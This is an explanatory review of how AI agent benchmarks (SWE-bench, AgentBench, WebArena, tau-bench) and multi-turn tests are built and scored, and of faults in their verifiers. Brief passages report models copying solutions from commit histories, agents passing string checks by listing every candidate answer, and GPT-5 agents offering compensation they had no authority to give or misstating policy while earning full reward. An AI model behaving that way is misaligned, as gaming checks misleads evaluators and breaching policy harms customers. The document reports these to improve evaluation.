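# Evaluating AI agents in multi-turn interaction with users

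## What SWE-bench, AgentBench and WebArena measure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or click through websites until it decides the job is finished. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most agent benchmarks are single-round, meaning that they supply one complete instruction, leave the agent to work alone and score only the result, regardless of how many actions it took. People who use agents tend to begin with an incomplete request, then answer questions, correct mistakes and change their minds. Newer benchmarks therefore include a simulated or real user who interacts with the agent during the task.

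Comparing the two kinds of test requires counting both turns and steps. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the user's next message. A step is one agent action, such as a command or a click. A turn can contain hundreds of steps, and a single-round benchmark has exactly one turn.

SWE-bench, AgentBench and WebArena all appeared in 2023 and are among the best-known single-round benchmarks.

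### Three tasks from instruction to score

SWE-bench draws on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users file issues to report bugs or request features, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that had been merged by the maintainers, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

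One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue reports that a Sphinx extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. The tested model receives the issue and the codebase and must return a patch, a file listing the lines to change, without seeing the tests. A verifier, the program that decides whether the final result is correct, applies the patch and runs the tests. At least one test fails without a proper fix, and a median of 51 more check that existing features still work. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. On the Sphinx issue, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks edited the right function but wrote the code as though the setting were always on. The attempt earned no credit because it failed a test that builds documentation with the setting off.

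Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. It had no tools and wrote each patch in a single reply, using files that a search program had selected. Current agents search for the files themselves. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a newer coding benchmark of 100 tasks, the median run took 33 to 166 steps, depending on the model, all within one turn (Pigott, 2026).

AgentBench covers eight environments: an operating system, a database, a knowledge graph (a large store of linked facts), a card game, lateral thinking puzzles, a simulated household, an online shop and general web browsing. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on them, with 1,091 tasks in the main test set. In the operating-system environment, the agent gets a fresh Linux machine and either a question or a chore. In the worked example included in every model's instructions, the agent has to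 count the files in the directory /etc. It lists the directory, but the output is too long and gets cut off. It then feeds the listing to a command that counts lines, gets 220, and submits that as its answer. A series of scripts then checks whether the answer is right or, for a chore, whether the machine is in the right state. The agent fails if it has not finished within eight rounds.

GPT-4 solved 42.4% of AgentBench's operating-system tasks. Its overall score was 4.01, and Claude 2 came second with 2.49. AgentBench calculates the overall score by dividing a model's score in each environment by the average of all tested models there, then taking the mean over the eight environments. A score of 1 is therefore the average for the models tested in 2023, and easy environments don't outweigh hard ones.

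*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks set in working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office, all filled with data from real sites. One task is to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent reads the page as text, with a number for each button and field, and clicks and types until it stops. The verifier then finds the newest post and checks that its address includes the New York forum and its body includes the words "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route to that state. When a task asks for information instead, the verifier compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, checks that the answer contains the reference, or has GPT-4 judge whether the two mean the same thing.

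The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks in WebArena. Five computer science students, who tried one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78.24%. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the right response is to report that. When GPT-4 was instructed to stop at impossible tasks, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones. Agents in WebArena can continue or give up, but they cannot ask the user to clarify a request.

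### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

Papers use "multi-turn" for both exchanges with a user and exchanges with an environment. Liu and colleagues use it in the second sense when they describe AgentBench as a multi-turn test and estimate that its problems take 5 to 50 turns. Because chat models expect messages from a user, AgentBench delivers the machine's output under the user's label, and the instructions for the operating-system tasks give the "user" the role of Linux. But Linux has no goals and no knowledge of the task's purpose. Its replies are the results of the agent's steps, so the whole exchange fits inside one turn of a conversation with a user.

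Multi-turn interaction can also mean an exchange with a person who has information the agent needs. The agent can't run a command to find out how much a customer wants to spend or which of two designs a colleague prefers. It has to ask or guess, and the person's reply may change the task.

AgentBench's lateral thinking puzzles come close to testing interaction with a user. An automated host knows the full story behind a strange event, and the agent has to reconstruct it by asking questions that the host answers only with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". GPT-4 recovered 16.6% of the plot points on average, its lowest score in any environment. Across all models, 82.5% of the puzzle runs ended because the agent ran out of rounds or began repeating itself. But the host has no goal of its own, never volunteers information and never changes its mind, so the puzzles test good guessing more than helping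 someone.

### What single-round tests do well

Leaving the user out makes scores easier to compare and runs easier to repeat. A program applies the same rule to every attempt, so two laboratories can compare scores without disagreeing over subjective judgments. Software containers, which package a whole environment, restore the same starting state before each run. Nobody has to play the customer, which makes repeated runs affordable. Pigott ran seven models five times each and obtained 3,495 scored runs. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times to find the tasks that the model could not reliably solve. Full runs can still be expensive, so SWE-bench and WebArena have smaller editions, of 300 and 165 tasks respectively.

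The design also makes failures easier to interpret. If the instruction was complete and the verifier is correct, the agent is at fault.

### Faults in the verifiers, and where scores stand

Some SWE-bench tests were too specific, and some issues were too vague to determine one solution. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure, and scores on it became standard in model announcements. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

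The evidence on faulty tests comes from 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't mention. For example, one task from the code checker pylint is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't describe. One task from the algebra library SymPy describes a missing root in a function for modular arithmetic, but the original pull request fixed three separate issues and its tests cover all three.

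About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. An agent that passed none of them could score at most 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Contamination means that models saw the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, in up to 15 exchanges per task, to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of particular fixes, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier. A model that remembers the original fix can also pass the faulty tests, by supplying a name it could not otherwise guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the issue did not require but that a later release of the software had introduced.

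As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages (Center for AI Safety, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Scores on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

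Verifiers also err in the agent's favour. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that incorrect patches can pass on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and that weak tests make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Maintainers may also reject a patch that works. The research organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them, and found that they would not have merged many of those that passed the tests.

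WebArena's scoring problems come mostly from how it compares strings. *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 tasks in which an answer passes if it contains the reference text, against 45 that require an exact match. An agent can pass the looser check by listing every candidate answer. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overstatement at 5.2%. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the verifier also fails successful runs, often because a correct answer is in the wrong format. This lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points across four setups of GPT-5.5. The two findings are compatible because Gan and colleagues reviewed only runs marked as failures, so their audit could only raise scores.

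Some WebArena tasks are faulty. Of the 684 tasks that *WebChoreArena* (2025) studied, three strong agents all failed 229, and the paper traced the failures on about 134 of these, a fifth of the total, to errors in the task or its scoring. A repaired edition, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and reference answers and, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), evaluators that always return the same verdict on the same run. *Web$hell* (2026) could use only 789 of its 812 tasks, because the others need a Wikipedia archive that could no longer be downloaded.

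In late 2026, a high score on SWE-bench Verified does little to distinguish the leading models. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*. The main results table in Cognition's November 2026 model announcement, *Introducing SWE-2.1*, includes none of the three benchmarks and reports newer coding tests instead. Those tests leave more room for improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 47.3 on one of them, FrontierCode 2.0, and it leads ExpertCrowd-SWE with 67.3% on tasks that Pigott chose for their difficulty. On WebArena-Lite, the best GPT-5.5 setup that Gan and colleagues audited reached 38.18% after correction. That result is for one model limited to 25 actions, and other agents may well do better. The AgentBench figures describe models from 2023 and don't show how current ones perform.

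### Simulated users

A programmer who got the pylint issue from a colleague could have asked what to call the function, but an agent in a single-round benchmark has nobody to ask. An underspecified request, one that omits information needed to complete the task as the user wants it, is therefore a defect in such a benchmark, and OpenAI's reviewers tried to remove tasks with this problem. Tests of interaction use underspecified requests deliberately, so they need someone who can supply the missing information.

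Multi-turn evaluations usually rely on a user simulator, a language model instructed to play a user whose goal the tested agent cannot see. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* compares the instructions for two such simulators and finds much the same parts in both. A persona sets how the user behaves, and hidden information specifies what the user wants. In a travel-planning test, this was a trip for two to two cities in New York, with Mexican and Indian food and a budget of $6,300. Guidelines require the simulator to be vague at first and reveal the details gradually. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute because they contain only the user's replies to what the old agent wrote. If a new agent asks a question that the old one didn't, the recording has no answer to it.

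Simulated users are older than language models. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, built them to test and train a system over thousands of calls. Some simulators kept a goal and a list of things still to say, and used hand-written rules to pick the next item. Others were statistical and sampled each reply according to how often callers in recorded dialogues had responded that way to the same kind of question. In both cases, the designers had to decide in advance what kinds of things a user could say. A simulator that uses a language model can say nearly anything, which makes it more flexible and harder to control.

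τ-bench, for customer-service agents, and SWE-Interact, for coding agents, are two of the current tests built on such simulators. The table compares tests of this kind with the three single-round benchmarks.

| Test | Who or what holds the information | Can the goal change? | What decides the score | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The issue text and the codebase | No | Unit tests on the final code | One in the original study |
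| AgentBench | The instruction and the environment; in the puzzles, a host | No | Depends on the environment: checking scripts, answers, games won | One in the original study |
| WebArena | The instruction and the websites | No | The state of the site, or the answer | One in the original study |
| Interactive tests with a user simulator | The simulated user holds part of it | In some tests | The final state, sometimes with a rubric (a fixed list of goals that a judge marks as met or unmet) | Often several |

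Repeated runs matter more in the last row because the simulator adds randomness. It may word the same goal differently on each run, or mention a detail early in one conversation and late in the next. A single failure could therefore be due to the agent or to how the simulator happened to behave, and telling which requires more runs.

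## How performance changes when an instruction is spread over several turns

Single-round benchmarks don't test whether an agent can resolve a misunderstanding through conversation. For example, someone who asks a colleague for "the sales figures" may want only last month's, and may not realise the request was unclear until the wrong table arrives. The colleague can ask which month, or repeat the request back to check it. If the wrong table has already been sent, the two can work out where they misunderstood each other and correct it.

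The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described the process in 1991 and called it grounding. They argued that people who do something together rely on common ground, the knowledge they know they share. They add to it as they talk, which requires evidence that they have understood each other. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* lists three kinds of evidence from the theory. A listener can acknowledge the last remark, for instance with "right", take a relevant next turn, such as a reply that fits the question, or show continued attention without words. Only the first two are available in a text chat.

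Language models do little of this checking. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Shaikh and colleagues that people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. It also cites a study by Chang and colleagues in which people hired to pass complete instructions on to a chatbot revealed the whole instruction only 34% of the time. The paper then measures how a model's answers change when the same information arrives in pieces.

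### Cutting an instruction into shards

The experiment splits each instruction from single-turn benchmarks into shards, short messages that each add one piece of information. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The first shard only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more add that he is fighting his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A model that answers before learning about the melting will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

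GPT-4o proposed the shards, and the researchers edited them by hand. The first shard had to give the overall aim, the others had to make sense in any order, and the full set had to preserve everything needed for the answer. The researchers then tested the shards joined into one message, once in order and once shuffled, and dropped any instruction for which either version's score was below 80% of the original's.

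GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, and each turn it reveals at most one shard, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. Whenever the model gives a full answer, a program scores it, and the conversation ends once an answer is correct or the shards run out. Two of the six tasks, captioning and summarising, need no simulator, because the model has to produce a new version after every message. The researchers read 200 of the conversations and found that errors by the simulator or the scoring programs hurt the model in about 2% of them.

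*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a later conference version, points out that the model gets credit for its best answer in any turn. The scoring therefore favours conversations, because the model has several chances to answer in a conversation but only one when it is given a single message.

The researchers compared five conditions:

- Full: the model gets the original instruction in one message.
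- Concat: the model gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- Sharded: the user reveals the shards one turn at a time.
- Recap: a sharded conversation, followed by one last message that restates every shard.
- Snowball: each turn adds a shard and repeats all the earlier ones.

Concat is there as a control. If cutting up and rewording the instruction loses information, concat scores should fall along with sharded ones.

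The main experiment covered full, concat and sharded. It tested 15 models on about 600 instructions from six tasks, with ten runs per condition, which made more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best at the time. These are GPT-4.1's average scores, out of 100:

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
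|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task in the sharded condition than in the full one, by 39% on average. Concat scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. The 39% is a relative drop that weights all tasks equally. GPT-4.1's low summary score and high database score both halved, so the two drops count equally. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, lost about as much as the rest.

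### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer solve some tasks, or because it now solves them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction to distinguish these two causes. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, an estimate of how well the model does when a run goes well. They defined unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good runs and bad ones. They calculated both for each instruction, then averaged them over all instructions.

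Suppose a model writes a caption for the same table ten times. With the full instruction it scores 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. The mean is 89. Aptitude, the 90th percentile, is 95, and unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, is 15. With the instruction split into shards, it scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90. The mean drops to 58. Aptitude falls only to 90, but unreliability rises to 70, so the model can still write a good caption but does so much less consistently.

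On pass-or-fail tasks each run scores 0 or 100, and unreliability is roughly the share of instructions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Laban's team gives the example of a model whose average over ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. If it now always solves six of them and never solves the other four, aptitude is 60 and unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them six or seven times out of ten, aptitude is still 90 and unreliability is also 90. (Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, measures consistency too, but it needs a pass or fail for each run.)

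In the experiment, aptitude was 16% lower on average when the instruction was sharded than when it was given in full, and unreliability was 112% higher. GPT-4.1's aptitude fell from 82 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 14 to 47. Weak models were already inconsistent with full instructions, so their unreliability rose less. Llama 3.1 8B's went from 49 to 56. Most models ended up with an unreliability near 50 in sharded conversations, so strong models largely lost the big advantage in consistency they had with full instructions.

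### Why scores fall

In one conversation about the calories in pastries, Llama 3.1 8B responded to a vague first message by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept updating these invented pastries as real information arrived, and finally gave the figure for the blueberry muffins alone instead of the requested total. Laban's team found several such patterns in the transcripts.

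Early answers were associated with lower scores. On the coding and maths tasks, runs where the model first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so these figures don't prove that waiting would have helped. Models also tended to patch an earlier answer instead of starting again. Their answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than with full instructions.

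Longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks, perhaps because they contain more guesses, which the model later treats as the user's requirements. In the summarising task, where documents arrived over several turns, models cited those from the middle turns less often. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second and third turns.

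The recap condition gives some evidence that a bad conversation keeps hurting a model's performance even after the user restates everything. On four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in sharded conversations, 76.6 with a recap and 90.9 in concat. In both recap and concat, the model reads all the shards together in one message. The main difference is that the recap follows a conversation in which the model has already gone wrong, and this seems to lower the average by about 14 points. Laban's team therefore advises users to ask a model that has gone wrong to consolidate everything they have told it, and to start a new conversation with the result.

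Other remedies helped less than recap. Snowball is more practical because nobody has to know which turn is the last, but it brought GPT-4o only to 65.3. Laban and colleagues also warned the model that the user would probably reveal the task gradually, which added 1%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, helped mainly with full instructions. At zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulator's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

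In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's earlier answers cause the loss in performance. They took finished sharded conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, although in about a third of cases the model had done clearly worse in conversation than with the full instruction. This suggests that the model's own wrong answers were not the main problem. The requirements were still scattered over several messages, which may itself lower performance.

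Blanking every reply also deletes useful work, so gains and losses may partly cancel out. Li's team therefore took 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one such edit improved the result. This figure overstates the benefit, because each conversation usually got several tries and a rerun can succeed by luck. But on one model, Qwen3-14B, the edits still improved results more than unedited reruns did. So a model's earlier answers do harm in some conversations, but they explain only part of the drop.

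### How artificial the test is

Laban and colleagues concede that revealing a task one fact at a time can seem unrealistic, so they also tested coarser splits in an experiment they call gradual sharding. They took 31 instructions, each split into eight shards, and merged the shards to make versions with two to seven. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's was 32, 45 and 56. For both models, more than half of the increase appeared with just two shards, so the effect doesn't depend on splitting the instruction finely.

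The researchers conclude that the number of pieces makes no major difference to reliability, which understates the further rise for GPT-4o. The 31 instructions were also unusually complex. A typical instruction has three to five shards, and half of an eight-shard instruction leaves out a lot. The experiment therefore answers the objection well for complicated requests but less well for simple ones.

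Spreading an instruction over several turns doesn't lower performance on some tasks. GPT-4o's score didn't fall when it translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, because each message added text to translate but left the earlier sentences as they were. In the snowball problem, however, the detail about melting changes the whole answer. Laban's team expects losses mainly on tasks like this, where the output has to meet several requirements and any new one can affect all of it.

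In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that the simulated user responds to a wrong answer by supplying the next shard without saying that anything was wrong. They argue that models often take this as confirmation of their assumptions. Grounding theory makes this a reasonable reading, because a relevant next turn normally counts as evidence of understanding, and a person who moves on without complaint seems to have accepted the answer. Many real users would have said that the answer was wrong and started a repair.

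Laban's team thinks the test instead underestimates the drop in performance. Its simulated users always end up supplying everything the model needs, and they never misunderstand a term or give up in frustration, so real conversations could go worse. The experiment can't show which of these effects is larger, and the conference version describes it as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural dialogue.

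Liu's team also puts its argument as a formula. Let C be the conversation so far, I what the user intends and R the response. Then, summing over all the things the user might intend,

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Liu's team holds that when a user reveals an instruction gradually, the model gets worse at working out the task from the conversation, P(I | C), but not at carrying out a task it has understood, P(R | I). The team also holds that larger models can't fix this because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

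The claim about larger models doesn't follow, and the team's remedy is evidence against it. The team had a language model rewrite each conversation as one complete instruction, following general rules that a model had derived from a few examples per task. With these rewritten instructions, GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriting model had no extra facts about the particular task, so much of what GPT-5.2 needed must already have been in the conversation.

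### Results with newer models

The effect has shrunk since 2025 but has not gone away, and estimates of its size now differ widely. The original paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) provides the code to repeat the experiment. When Laban's team reran it on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop went from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The biggest improvement was on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already lost only 16% there in the original experiment.

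Liu and colleagues found larger drops. Averaged over four of the six tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They put the shards in a fixed, logical order, so a confusing order can't explain the drops. Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop depends on both the task and the model. The models that did best with full instructions did not necessarily hold up best in conversation.

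*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports some much smaller losses. The paper is mainly about users who change their minds, but one condition isolates gradual disclosure. The user starts with part of the task and adds information in each of the next two turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, one message | GPT-5.1, three turns | GPT-5.5, one message | GPT-5.5, three turns |
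|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 98 | 97 | 99 | 96 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 72 | 72 | 80 | 76 |
| BrowseComp+ (search) | 49 | 45 | 65 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72 | 50 | 86 | 80 |

The coding figures come from 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's six-point drop amounts to three tasks. GPT-5.1 lost eleven tasks. In the study's longer conversations it often reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, and this may also have lowered its coding score. GPT-5.5's drop on search is harder to dismiss, because it was 19 points on 100 tasks.

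Tack's team found that GPT-5.5 lost three points on maths, whereas Liu's team saw GPT-5.2 fall from 94.5% to 69.6% on problems from the same collection. The tests differed as well as the models. Tack's team split the problems into fewer pieces and mostly used scripted user messages, with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". These openings signal to the model that its earlier answer may no longer hold. Liu's simulated user did not reliably give that signal. Neither study varied these features separately, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to a better model and how much to an easier conversation.

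Training can also reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained five models to hold back their answers in the early turns and then respond as they would have to the complete instruction. They conclude that this removes most of the loss, and the trends were consistent across all five models and on two kinds of task outside the training set. With only about 100 test instructions per task, they could not measure precisely how much of the loss remained.

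## Scoring customer-service conversations by their outcome

Most of the experiments with divided instructions score only what the model writes, so a premature answer does no damage outside the conversation. A customer-service agent also acts while it talks, so if it guesses too early, it may cancel the wrong order or refund the wrong card. In June 2024 Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released τ-bench, a benchmark for this setting. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task the agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program scores the conversation mainly by comparing the shop's or airline's final database with the correct one.

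### How a conversation runs

The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline's database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access them only through tools, 15 for the shop and 13 for the airline. About half the tools look things up, and the other half make changes, such as cancelling an order or rebooking a flight.

The agent also receives a written policy. It must establish who the customer is, and before it changes anything it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". Other rules limit what the company will do. For example, the airline allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking or when travel insurance covers the customer's reason. The cancellation tool works on any booking, so the agent has to check the conditions itself.

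A user simulator, GPT-4 in the original experiments, plays the customer. Its private instruction contains the customer's identity, goal and persona. The simulator has no access to the database or the policy, so it relies on the agent to explain what the company allows, as a real customer would. The conversation ends when the simulator sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

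### One correct final database

In one published task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return the water bottle from her order and exchange the pet bed and office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so she has to choose. Her instruction says that she will take whichever option saves her more money and that she wants to know how much each would save. It also describes her as sad, in debt and very brief.

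The agent has to find the customer's account, look up the order, find the cheapest bed and chair, and calculate how much each option saves. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the correct final database shows a return of the bottle and no exchange.

If the instruction didn't mention saving money, the simulated customer might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. Both could be good service, but the verifier has only one correct database to compare with, so it would fail one of them. The designers therefore ran trial conversations, read them, and rewrote any instructions that allowed more than one outcome. The agent can still word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order, since neither affects the final database.

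The reward is a product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first, r_action, is 1 if the final database matches the one the reference solution produces, and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, which for Davis means the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the savings scores 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that gives both figures but then makes the exchange also scores 0.

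### What the reward misses

An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the policy but still earn the full reward of 1, because the database records the return but not whether she agreed to it. The designers acknowledged this and treated a reward of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for a good conversation.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found similar cases in GPT-5's airline conversations. A language-model judge flagged 32 runs that had earned full reward, and the researchers confirmed that the agent had broken procedure in 30 of them. In 13 it acted against the policy, for instance by offering compensation it had no authority to give. In 11 it misstated parts of the policy, such as the cancellation rules or what the insurance covers. A misstatement like this may lead the customer to make a bad decision later, but it doesn't change the database.

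Tasks that call for a refusal are even easier to pass for the wrong reason. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, the correct final database is identical to the initial one. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. On the airline set, such an agent would have scored higher than GPT-4o, which solved about 35% of the tasks. They also found that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by sending the customer the entire database.

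A task in the current version of the benchmark, reproduced in EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, still has this weakness. The user, Emma Kim, wants to cancel a trip, but only if she gets a refund. If the agent refuses, she objects that someone told her she didn't need insurance. According to the task file, the agent should refuse, but the score depends only on the database and a check for required information, and this task requires none. An agent that refused for an invented reason would score as well as one that explained the rule.

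Some later benchmarks add a second kind of check. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test of business workflows that keeps the database comparison and, in 30 cases, also uses a yes-or-no rubric to check whether the final reply meets a specific requirement.

Comparing databases catches unwanted changes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many more or fewer tool calls agents made than the reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. The scoring itself explains much of this difference, because an unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database. Even so, asking for confirmation before making changes seems to help. On a corrected set of airline tasks, one Qwen3 model scored 58.0% by default and 68.7%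 with a safeguard that made it get confirmation before every change and also trimmed the conversation history.

The timing of the comparison also matters. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database to replay the reference solution and never restores the state the agent left. The first score is unaffected, but a program that reads the database afterwards is no longer reading the agent's result.

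### Errors in the reference solutions

In the first experiments, GPT-4o scored highest, with about 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. GPT-5 later reached 81.6% and 62.5% on the leaderboard for τ²-bench, a 2025 successor that kept both task sets and added one in which the customer must act too. On the version in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5 scored 82.5% and 58.0%. That airline score came from one attempt at each task and had a standard error of 7 points, so it is compatible with the leaderboard result.

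Errors in the benchmark caused many of the remaining airline failures. Cuadron's team, at Amazon, reviewed every task by hand and estimated that errors capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. In one airline task, a customer whose flight was late doesn't want to change or cancel his booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the reference solution sends him $150, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In one shop task, the reference solution exchanges an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids.

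Other tasks had more than one correct outcome. One customer could reasonably have ended up with either no bags or three free ones, but the verifier accepted only the booking with none. Cuadron's team also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions to be underspecified. In one, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card", but the account has two, and only one of them produces the database state that the verifier accepts.

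The team corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking 235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. It had also looked weak on Princeton University's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, where it scored 48% and the older o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56%. Perhaps a model that follows the policy closely loses more points when the reference solution violates that policy, though a difference of a few points on 50 tasks could also be chance. Test settings also affect scores. GPT-5's 45.3% is far below its 62.5% on the τ²-bench leaderboard,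 and Cuadron's team used a different model as the customer.

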